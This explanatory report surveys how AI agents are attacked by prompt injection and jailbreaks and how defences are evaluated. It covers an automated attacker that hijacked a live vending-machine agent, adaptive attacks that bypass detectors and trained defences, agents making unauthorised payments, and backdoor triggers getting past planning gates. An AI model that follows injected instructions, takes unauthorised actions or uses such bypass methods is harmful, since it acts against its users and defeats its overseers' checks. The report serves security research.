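GPT-Red learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which models compete against each other. Each round starts with a scenario that specifies what counts as a successful attack and what GPT-Red can control, such as part of a file, a web page banner or a tool's output. GPT-Red writes an attack, observes the defending model's response and tries again. It receives a reward if it causes a valid failure, while the defender receives one if it resists the attack and completes its original task.

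Without the last condition, a defender could win by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, attacks that used to work stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied ones. OpenAI says it used about as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training on text.

To test GPT-Red in an unfamiliar setting, OpenAI built an internal copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and used GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human attackers did so in 13%. In its description, OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side had. If the human figure comes from the original contest, those attackers had limited time with GPT-5.1, which was added only for the second main round. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that scenarios no contestant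 could break may still be easy for a better attacker.

GPT-Red also attacked a working product. Andon Labs had supplied OpenAI's office with a vending machine run by an AI agent. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on, where it could see the agent's tool calls. GPT-Red revised its attacks there and then used the result on the real machine. It reached all three of its goals:

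- It cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of 50 cents.
- It had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents.
- It cancelled another customer's order.

This is better evidence about real deployments than the Arena figure, because the attack had to carry over from the simulation to the live machine. But the simulation was unusually good. An outsider would have to build one from whatever they could learn about the system, and every mistake in it would make the attack less likely to carry over. The result also covers only one machine, and OpenAI was still testing new safeguards for that machine when it published the result.

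### Training a model against its attacker

In adversarial training, a developer generates attacks on a model and trains it to resist them. OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red this way on each production model since GPT-5.3, and then used the finished version to train GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest model at the time. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Its accuracy was above 97% on several tests of indirect injection involving developer tools and web browsing.

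In one type of attack, the attacker writes text that imitates the model's own private reasoning, as if the model had already considered the request and approved it. OpenAI says that an early GPT-Red found this "novel class" of direct attacks, which succeeded up to 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already listed faked reasoning among the common strategies of its 2025 contestants, and in the Arena it had the highest success rate of 27 strategies, at 4.3%. GPT-Red may have contributed much stronger versions of a known attack, which would still be valuable for training.

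A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more requests. OpenAI checked for this and reports that the improvement didn't come from refusing legitimate requests and that general abilities were unaffected.

The 0.05% figure is the hardest to interpret because the attacker, GPT-Red, was the one GPT-5.6 Sol had trained against. OpenAI kept the test scenarios out of training, so the model couldn't have memorised them, but it may have learned to resist GPT-Red's particular methods. A more demanding test would train a new attacker against the finished model. That attacker would probably find new weaknesses, since OpenAI says that scaling up self-play kept revealing new threats that could break existing models.

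Unlike fixed test suites and occasional competitions, adversarial training gives defenders new attacks as quickly as the model learns to resist old ones. But it requires a lot of computing power and access to the model's training, so a business that rents a model has to rely on the developer to do it.

### What each design can and cannot show

The Arena study alone reports three success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. Contestants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, which matters to an operator who can block an attacker after a few failures. They broke the model in 35% of the scenarios, which matters to an operator whose attackers can keep trying unnoticed. Of the replayed attacks, 2.5% worked on it, which describes the danger from attacks already in circulation. Quoting any one of these as "the" attack success rate leaves out information the reader needs.

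| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite with simulated tools (InjecAgent, AgentDojo, AgentHarm) | How models compare on identical, known attacks, at low cost | Resistance to new attacks or to an attacker who adapts |
| Fixed suite on a live installation (LivePI) | Failures caused by the software around the model, and real side effects | How other products or settings would fare |
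| Public competition (Agent Red Teaming, the Arena) | That motivated people can find an attack, and which strategies they discover | How often real attacks succeed, or a fair ranking of scenarios that drew different effort |
| Replay of winning attacks | Which weaknesses models share | Resistance to attacks written for the model under test |
| Trained attacker (GPT-Red) | How far a tireless attacker gets, and whether training fixes what it finds | That no other attacker would find something it missed |

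## What developers' release tests report

Anthropic and OpenAI attack their own models before release and publish some of the results in system cards. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared what four developers had published on prompt injection for their spring 2026 models.

| Developer and model | Tests | Kinds of agent covered | Results for repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's ART benchmark, a tool called Shade, and a browser test with 129 environments | Tool use, coding, computer use, browsing | 1, 10 and 100 attempts on ART; 1 and 200 on coding and computer use |
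| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Known attacks through connectors (links to outside services) | Connectors only | No, a single score |
| Google, Gemini 3.x | None | None | No |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo | AgentDojo's simulated tasks | No |

These results don't support a ranking of the four developers. Google's lack of figures doesn't show that Gemini was easy to attack, and OpenAI's single score came from the connectors test. By September, OpenAI had dropped that test from its card for GPT-6 Astra because recent models had saturated it.

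The newest models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were released in November 2026. Most of the rates below are for models released earlier that year.

### From one attempt to fifteen

Published success rates for repeated attempts don't always match the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the success rate of one attempt and *k* is the number of attempts. On Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, a single attempt against Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, reportedly succeeds 0.2% of the time. For 15 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.998^15, or 3.0%, but the rate in Anthropic's card is 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

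Rounding could explain much of the gap. A true rate of 0.15% would also appear as 0.2%, and it would give 2.2% for 15 attempts. Averaging can explain the rest. OpenAI describes its own results on the Gray Swan benchmark as the chance of at least one success within *k* attempts, averaged across behaviours (the harmful actions an attacker tries to cause). If there are *N* behaviours and behaviour *i* has its own single-attempt rate *p_i*, the published rate is

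(1/*N*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *p_i*)^*k*]

Putting the average of the *p_i* into the simple formula gives a different result. Suppose a test has 30 scenarios. In 29 of them the attack never works, and in the last one it works 6% of the time. The average single-attempt rate is 6% divided by 30, or 0.2%. After 15 attempts, the attacker has about a 60% chance of having broken the weak scenario and no chance of having broken the others. The average over all 30 scenarios is 2.0%.

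These scenarios are invented, and other mixtures would give the same two rates. But for a given average, unequal difficulty always lowers the repeated-attempt rate, because further attempts add nothing once a scenario is broken or if it can't be broken.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. If all 30 scenarios had a rate of 0.2%, 200 attempts on each would break about a third of them. In the invented mixture, 200 attempts on each would break only the weak one. Most operators would therefore be safer than the published average suggests, but if an operator's agent resembled the weak scenario, each attempt on it would succeed at 30 times the average rate.

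Claude Opus 4.6 had a much larger gap. In a test where it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card. If every scenario had been equally hard, attackers would have broken more than 99% of them within 25 attempts, but they had broken only 78.6% by the 200th. So some scenarios must have been very easy to break, while about a fifth withstood all 200 attempts.

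### The same model on different surfaces

Developers use the word "surface" for the kind of environment an agent works in, such as a code editor, a browser or a whole desktop. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 is from a run without safeguards, and adding them reduced it to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts even without safeguards. A company that relied only on the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of giving the model control of a desktop.

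Neither result is very precise. The two desktop rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so that test may have been small, and the safeguards may have prevented success in just three scenarios. If the coding test consisted of 200 independent attempts in all, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5% (at 95% confidence).

A model can also lead on one kind of test and not on another. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, the model had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, but it scored between two earlier Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use safety tests.

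Scores also depend on whether the injection is direct or indirect. In OpenAI's update of 7 October 2026, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The failure rates were therefore 0.01% and 2.87%, so indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often. TechRepublic had reported that GPT-5.6 also did worse against indirect injection. The indirect score is the relevant one for an assistant like Maria's, which serves one honest user and reads mail from strangers.

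An agent can also do harm on these surfaces without any planted instructions. OpenAI tested its models in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales software, and made the tasks hard with ambiguous requests, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 6.8%. A written policy on when to stop and ask the user lowered the rates to 7.4% and 4.3%.

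A mistaken payment of this kind doesn't count as a successful attack, but Maria would still lose the money. OpenAI built the tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't predict how often Astra makes them in ordinary use. They do show that an injection score measures only part of what can go wrong when an agent has access to a bank account.

### The same model on different attacks

Both companies use attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The table gives the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 15 attempts.

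| Model | Broken within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because the two companies ran different selections of attacks. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from the Arena's first-quarter and April 2026 rounds. Anthropic reportedly used 1,130 for its Opus 5 card. The larger set may contain harder attacks, or more that work well against OpenAI's models. The model may also have changed between the tests, since OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models can come from later versions of them.

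The table therefore doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is 4.25 times as easy to break as Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both sets of attacks, so it can be used for a rough adjustment. Opus 5's rate is a tenth of Sol's on Anthropic's set, and Astra's is just under a third of Sol's on OpenAI's set, so Astra's adjusted rate is still about three times Opus 5's. This adjustment assumes that changing the attacks affects every model in the same proportion, which may not be true.

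In comparing its own two models on this test, OpenAI describes the Astra version as having safeguards enabled but doesn't describe Sol that way. If Sol ran without them, some of the drop from Sol's 27.0% to Astra's 8.5% is due to the safeguards and not to the model.

Small differences in the table may mean nothing. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the Mythos versions in the latest pair and its predecessors differ only in having more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. These safeguards have little to do with most injections, so the 0.2-point difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is probably noise. Opus 5's lead of 0.6 points over Mythos 5 is not much bigger.

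OpenAI also has an internal test in which its automated attacker, GPT-Red, writes the injections. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate against indirect injections was 0.21%, down from 3.77%. GPT-6 Sol's failure rate was 2.87%, which is almost 14 times Astra's if OpenAI used the same test for both.

The averaging formula allows a comparison between this internal rate and the Gray Swan rate. Assuming that repeated attempts on a scenario are independent, unequal difficulty can only lower the rate for repeated attempts, so a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts requires an average single-attempt rate of at least 0.59%. The Arena's attacks, which people had written months earlier for other models, therefore succeeded against Astra at least 2.8 times as often as GPT-Red's did.

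This result is odd if GPT-Red is a much better attacker, as it was in OpenAI's comparison with human contestants. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so they have learned to resist its methods in particular. The two tests also use different scenarios, and Gray Swan selected its 1,810 attacks, while GPT-Red's average may include all its weak attempts. Whatever the cause, Gray Swan's test gives a more useful estimate of how Astra handles attacks it wasn't trained on.

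### Jailbreak results

OpenAI tests for jailbreaks in two ways, both on the model alone, without the classifiers that also screen requests in its products.

In the first test, OpenAI runs a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and measures how often the model refuses to give unsafe help. Attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote the prompts. GPT-6 Astra refuses at a high rate and more often than its predecessors, but OpenAI notes that this gap is expected. The attacker models were instructed to break earlier GPT models, so the set contains many prompts chosen because they worked on those models. Astra would score better than them even if it were no more robust in general.

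OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data, so a model that had merely learned to recognise the style of its training attacks would do noticeably worse on that half.

The second test uses attackers that converse with the model and change their approach over several turns based on its answers. OpenAI didn't use these attackers in training either, and says they differ a lot from the ones it did use. GPT-6 Astra again did better than earlier models. This is stronger evidence than the result on the fixed set, because these attackers could adapt to the new model.

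To pass this test, the model has to withstand every attempt, so the test is much harsher than the company's injection test, which averages over single queries. A model that failed 0.21% of the time would score 99.79% on an average, but about 81% if it had to withstand all of 100 independent attempts. A lower score for jailbreaks than for injections therefore doesn't show that the model resists jailbreaks less well.

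Some of the protection comes from outside the model, so it can change when the same model is used in another product. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat service, than through the API without a system prompt, because claude.ai adds safety instructions. It reported the same benefit for Mythos 5.1. On single harmful requests, that model gave undesirable responses somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, so a newer version isn't always better at refusing. But its resistance to indirect injection improved, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on its card.

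An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a model's refusals can depend heavily on one layer of safeguards. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) assessed several versions of the model before OpenAI released it on 17 November. The versions shared the same snapshot of the weights, taken during training, but had different safeguards. In one task, testers asked for help evading biological screening. An early version with the classifiers switched off rarely refused, although GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. Every version with the full production safeguards refused every request.

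After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task even without the classifiers. Jailbreaking the model alone would never have given the public this help, because an attacker would also have had to get past the classifiers. But the early version had only one working layer of protection instead of the two OpenAI intended. SecureBio found the gap because OpenAI let it test the layers separately, and a test of the complete product would not have revealed it. These results cover refusals of a harmful task and don't measure how well the updated version would resist a skilled jailbreaker.

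### Is browser injection nearly solved?

The Decoder bases its headline claim on Anthropic's browser test, in which attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios. VentureBeat's headline for an earlier comparison gave a 31% hijacking rate for Anthropic's browser agent before safeguards engaged. Even if the two rates are not strictly comparable, a drop that large within months is real progress, and it is consistent with Opus 5's low rate on Gray Swan's attacks.

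Zero failures in 129 scenarios doesn't show that the problem is solved. The true share of breakable scenarios could still be about 2.3%. Even that estimate treats the 129 as a random sample of what the agent will meet, whereas attackers look for the cases that work.

Anthropic had also used a browser test with 129 environments for Opus 4.8. If it was the same test, the company had time to study and correct the failures before Opus 5. Doing so is good practice, but it would make the test less informative about new attacks. According to The Decoder, the near-immunity applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 may get less protection.

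OpenAI's card reports several zeros of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, including one on a simulated message board filled with improper instructions. In another test, Astra never attacked servers outside its assigned task, but OpenAI cautions that this "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in real settings. The same reasoning applies to a browser test. The Decoder notes that OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

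The strongest reason for doubt is that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in far more scenarios than human attackers did in OpenAI's copy of the Arena. A model's score against one attacker can therefore be a poor guide to its score against another. Opus 5 is far more robust than GPT-5.1 and might do well against an attacker trained specifically to beat it in a browser, but a zero on 129 prepared scenarios isn't enough to show that it would.

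So far, the evidence supports only the claim that Opus 5 resists nearly all the attacks Anthropic has tried against it in Anthropic's own browser product. Someone who uses the model to compare hotel prices will mostly encounter injections that weren't written for a particular model, and those will probably fail. But a bank that lets it approve transfers has to expect attackers who will practise on the same model for weeks and use only the attacks that work.

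## Experiments on defences

A release test usually measures a model with all its defences in place. To measure what one defence contributes, researchers run the same agent with and without it. Most of the defences tested this way act at one of three points in the agent loop. Developers can train the model to rank its sources of instruction, which changes θ. They can add a detector for hostile text in the context C. Or they can strengthen the gate P so that it blocks certain actions whatever the model outputs.

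### Training the model to rank its sources

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, published in 2024, trains a model on examples containing messages of different rank, such as a system prompt and a tool result. The model learns to follow a lower-ranked message if it fits the higher-ranked one, and to answer as if the lower-ranked message were absent if the two conflict. An email asking Maria's assistant for her bank statements conflicts with her errand, so a well-trained model ignores the request and pays the bill.

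Early versions of the hierarchy gave limited protection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Existing attacks that had not been adapted to the defence succeeded 68% of the time on one set of tasks and 75% on another. OpenAI's 2026 models do far better, but OpenAI has also trained them against GPT-Red.

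Researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, developed SecAlign, which trains a model on pairs of answers to inputs that contain an injection. One answer carries out the user's task and the other obeys the injection. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. A later version, MetaSecAlign, is a trained model that anyone can download.

MetaSecAlign's attack success rate on AgentDojo depends heavily on the attacker. Its developers reported 2% with the suite's fixed attacks, and *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) measured 4.8% for the 70-billion-parameter version. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used attackers that could watch the defended agent and revise their text. Against them, the defences that had scored best on fixed attacks, including MetaSecAlign, failed up to 50% of the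 time. That study also used smaller models, which may explain part of the difference.

Narisetty and colleagues also cite a gradient-based attack on the original SecAlign that succeeded 88% of the time on one test set and 46% on another. The attack requires access to the model's weights.

### Filtering with detectors

A detector is usually a small model that scores incoming text. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the text. Developers can add a detector without retraining the agent's own model, but they have to choose the threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary emails.

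A detector that does perfectly on one test can do badly on another. On standard test sets, the detector Attention Tracker scored every attack as more suspicious than every harmless text. Narisetty and colleagues report that it missed 69% of attacks on another set, and all of them once the attackers inserted extra separators.

Other detectors watch the agent's behaviour. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pauses the agent whenever a tool returns something and reruns its next step with instructions removed from the outside text. The rerun can't affect anything outside it. If the proposed action disappears, the outside text probably caused it, and the agent continues with the cleaned version. Zhang and colleagues recorded no successful attacks from three families on AgentDojo, with false alarms in about 2% to 5% of harmless cases.

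Monitors of this kind can mistake legitimate reliance on outside text for an attack, and Ahad and colleagues also measured the effects of such mistakes. Turning on the monitor AgentWatcher cut attack success from 16% to 0%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 60% to 28%. AttriGuard, which checks whether the agent still makes a tool call when outside text has less influence, blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of matching unauthorised ones. The difference between those two rates could be due to chance, but a useful guard would block far more unauthorised actions than authorised ones.

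### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues attacked each one with methods adapted to it. In every method, the attacker repeatedly proposes some texts, scores them against the defended system and uses the best to produce the next batch.

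They ran this loop in four ways. The first used gradients. The second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI later did with GPT-Red. The third used search, keeping a pool of promising texts and having a language model produce variations. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attack | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
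| Spotlighting | Marks off outside text in the prompt | Above 95% | Search |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% | Search |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned on known jailbreaks | 98% | Reinforcement learning |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in a data field | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
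| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's task | 96% | Search |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Three detectors that classify text | Above 90% for each | Search |
| PIGuard | Detector that classifies text | 71% | Search |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text disrupts a secret dummy task | Bypassed in every case | Reinforcement learning |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares tool calls | 95% | Search, with knowledge of the design |

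With AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for spotlighting and sandwiching. Against MELON, the automated search reached a 76% success rate even before the attacker knew how the defence worked. On a subset of scenarios that both the search and human contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and the contestants together succeeded in all of them.

These percentages are closer to the share of scenarios that a persistent attacker can eventually break than to the success rate of a single email. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, showed them the detector's confidence score after each try. A stranger writing to Maria would normally have neither. Security researchers assume a strong attacker because a defence that works only when the attacker lacks knowledge or resources may fail at any time. The results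 are strong evidence against the original claims of robustness, but they don't predict how often the defences would fail in use.

Other studies have found smaller increases. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the most successful attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average when the attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they could adapt. *DefenseComposer* (2026) tested combinations of defences. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, but attacks written by a language model for each combination succeeded 8% to 11% of the time. Many of these attacks looked like ordinary task data, such as changed billing details. The combination of four defences did no better than one of the pairs (attacks succeeded 8% of the time against both), and the agent completed fewer tasks with all four.

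A low success rate for fixed attacks may not be due to the defence being tested. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that the standard fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so any defence added to that model would appear to work. The paper's adaptive attacks restored substantial success rates against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed attack.

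Nasr and colleagues see promise in searching for new attacks during training. In earlier work on image classifiers, only this approach made models meaningfully more robust; training on a fixed collection of attacks did not. OpenAI's training against GPT-Red follows the same principle, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign used mostly prepared examples.

### CaMeL, step by step

The third family of defences assumes that an attacker may fool the model, and relies on ordinary software to limit the consequences. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is the best-known example. It develops a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide the work between two language models, only one of which ever reads untrusted text. Maria's errand would run like this:

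1. The planning model receives her request and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the electricity bill, extracts the amount and account number, makes the payment, halves the amount and sends Tom a message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the amount and the account number. It has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only answers of the expected type.
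4. The interpreter tags both values with their source and with the people allowed to read them. When it halves the amount, the result keeps the tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the account number came from an email and isn't on Maria's list of known payees, the interpreter asks her before paying.

The stranger's request for bank statements has no effect because the program contains no step that fetches or sends them. The false account number is harder to stop because the quarantined model may copy it from the email and return it. The original two-model design would have paid that account. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledges this flaw and explains that CaMeL fixes it by tracking where each value came from.

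On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same model without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. Someone has to write its policies and keep them up to date, which Willison considers a serious burden for ordinary users.

The planning model also has to write the plan before anyone reads the untrusted text. That is no problem for Maria's errand, but the defence would give little help to the engineer who asked an agent to follow a runbook, because the planning model can't write steps that appear only in a document it hasn't read.

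### FIDES and Progent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also separates planning from reading but lets the planner choose its next step as results arrive. Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the permitted readers. If two documents have permitted readers S₁ and S₂, only the people in both lists, S₁ ∩ S₂, may read a text that combines them.

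The labels support two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted. It may send information to recipients R only if they all belong to the set of permitted readers S (R ⊆ S). To keep the planner's context trusted, FIDES replaces untrusted results with named placeholders. The planner can pass a placeholder to a tool or have a quarantined model examine its contents.

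Sometimes the planner needs to know what a text contains. Suppose a user wants a calendar entry if an email proposes a meeting. The quarantined model can answer "yes" or "no", and a developer may decide that one bit is too small to carry an instruction. The planner can then act on the answer without reading the email. An attacker can still invent a meeting, but can't turn the answer into an order to forward the inbox.

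Costa and colleagues counted 152 genuine injections against an ordinary agent on AgentDojo and none against FIDES. The zero is less impressive because they marked a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, and the defender of a real mailbox doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will choose. FIDES also reduced GPT-4o's average task completion over the four settings from about 84% to 50%. A stronger reasoning model handled FIDES's placeholders better, raising completion in the travel setting from 41% to 68%.

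Many of the lost tasks required the agent to act on what it read. Costa and colleagues classified about 44% of the banking tasks this way, but only 5% of the office tasks.

Progent is simpler to add to an existing agent because it checks only the name and arguments of each tool call. A language model reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted calls, such as searching the mailbox and paying the electricity company, and software blocks all others. As the agent gathers information, the model can propose a new list, which a solver (a program that checks logical statements) compares with the old one. The new list takes effect automatically only if every call it permits was already permitted. Otherwise it needs approval.

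Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of usefulness. In this test, every expansion of the initial list was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. The initial list alone, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, reduced the rate to 2.5%.

Progent's guarantee covers less than CaMeL's because Progent doesn't track where an argument came from. Suppose the first list lets Maria's assistant pay any account. After reading the stranger's email, the policy model might restrict payments to the stranger's account. That counts as a narrowing, so it takes effect without anyone's approval.

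| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the gate checks | Source and permitted readers of each value | Trust and permitted readers of the context and each value | Tool name and arguments |
| Who plans | A model that sees only the request | A model that sees the request and trusted results | The ordinary agent |
| Attacks on AgentDojo | None succeeded within its scope | From 152 successes to 0 | From 39.9% to 1.0% |
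| Tasks completed | 77%, against 84% without it | About 50%, against 84% without it | Little change |

The studies used different models, attacks and policies, so the last two rows can't be used to rank the systems. In Wang and colleagues' tests, defences of this third kind could cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent. Some kept attackers out by refusing so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

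### How well the gates have been tested

Narisetty and colleagues warn that confidence in these systems rests on the kind of evidence that Nasr and colleagues discredited for models and detectors. They overstate the problem when they say in their summary that every such system has faced only static attacks, since they mention exceptions in their own discussion. Shi and colleagues had tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, which raised its failure rate only slightly, and another group had tried Progent and CaMeL on harder tasks. The narrower complaint that nobody had put these systems through a common, independent test against attackers who know the design holds up better.

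They then ran their own small test of Progent with a weak open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack aimed at the model that writes Progent's policies succeeded 2.6% of the time, perhaps because disguising the text also made it less persuasive to the agent. Usefulness fell more than in the original study. Task completion under attack dropped from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, and they describe the result as preliminary.

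Other results from 2026 are mixed. *APEX* sets a contract from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, and plants decoy values that should never appear in an authorised action. It reports no successful adaptive attacks through tools, MCP servers or skills. *AutoDojo* found attacks that beat several systems of this kind, and they usually worked better when the gate included a language model. One such system, DRIFT, asks a model whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, so an attacker can try to persuade that model too.

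*INFUSE* (2026) tested simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent, adapted for agents that work through a command line. Neither clearly reduced attacks on any of the five models, while a defence built into the model did. Because the versions were simplified, these results don't show that the original systems are ineffective. But a command line is much harder to police than a payment form with separate fields for the amount and the account, because one command can do almost anything.

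### Harms the gates don't cover

Restricting an agent's actions does little about false content. If a user asks for a summary of three emails, an instruction in one of them can make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Under FIDES, the agent then sends the empty summary to the right person through a permitted call. CaMeL's designers explicitly leave this kind of harm out of scope. Maria's assistant might likewise report that her bill isn't due until next month, and she would pay late even though the assistant had taken no forbidden action.

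The same problem arises when an attacker influences a choice among permitted actions. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that persuade an agent to favour the attacker's product over other valid options, and they removed two such tests from AgentDojo. *APEX* excludes the case where a user authorises a reply to an email and the attacker controls only the reply's content.

Information can also leak through the pattern of an agent's actions. For example, a program might open a certain web page only if Maria's balance is above £10,000. The request contains no private data, but the page's owner learns something about her balance when it arrives. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two leaks of this general type against CaMeL itself. FIDES blocks direct flows of private data but not these indirect ones, because blocking them would rule out most useful work.

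All three systems also trust the user's request, so they don't address jailbreaks. If Maria herself asks for a scam message, the plan will include it. Even when she is honest, she may paste a stranger's text into her request without reading it, and the systems would then trust any instructions it contains.

### Asking the user

When the software can't decide, these systems usually ask the user. Confirmation works well if it is rare and the user can tell what the right answer is. Maria would probably notice a request to send her bank statements to an unknown address. If the question shows only an account number, she may not know whether it belongs to the electricity company. Showing her that the number came from an email whose sender had never written to her would help. The software should build the question from the actual tool call, since a manipulated model might describe the payment misleadingly.

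Frequent approval requests train people to click "yes". Willison notes that even cautious experts make mistakes, citing Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Progent asks for approval less often because it automatically handles updates that narrow its policy, which left only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo for a person to approve. When people reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed reviewers with strong security awareness, who would never approve unrestricted payments. Many customers of a consumer assistant would be less careful.

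### Stolen weights and backdoors

None of these defences keeps a thief from copying the weights or limits what the thief does with them. A stolen copy keeps the effects of training against injections, but not the detectors and gates, and that training mainly protects whoever runs the model from other people's text. A gate might, however, prevent a theft attempted by hijacking an agent inside the developer's network.

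The defences don't remove backdoors either. Teaching a model to rank its sources may leave a backdoor intact, as other kinds of further training have done, and a detector that looks for hostile instructions isn't designed to flag a harmless-looking trigger phrase. Gates are more useful against backdoors because they check the action regardless of why the model proposed it. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trustworthy, and Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change it. Neither group therefore tested a backdoored model, but their designs allow some predictions about how the defences would handle one.

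Suppose the trigger arrives in an email. Under CaMeL, only the quarantined model reads the email, and it can return a false value but can't call a tool. FIDES gives the same protection while the email stays behind a placeholder. If the planner opens the email, the context becomes untrusted and the first rule blocks consequential actions. Under Progent, the agent's model may attempt a harmful call, but the call fails unless the policy allows it or someone approves an expansion of the policy.

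A trigger in the user's own request is much more dangerous. If the poisoner chose a company's name as the trigger and Maria types it, the planning model misbehaves in a context that CaMeL and FIDES both treat as trusted. They still limit who may read her data, but a payment to an account number supplied by the planner could pass their checks. Progent also fails if the same backdoored model writes its policy, but it lets people set fixed rules that no model can override. A rule that the assistant may pay only the accounts on Maria's list would hold wherever the trigger appeared. The assistant could still pay one of those accounts too much.

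## Attacks on deployed products

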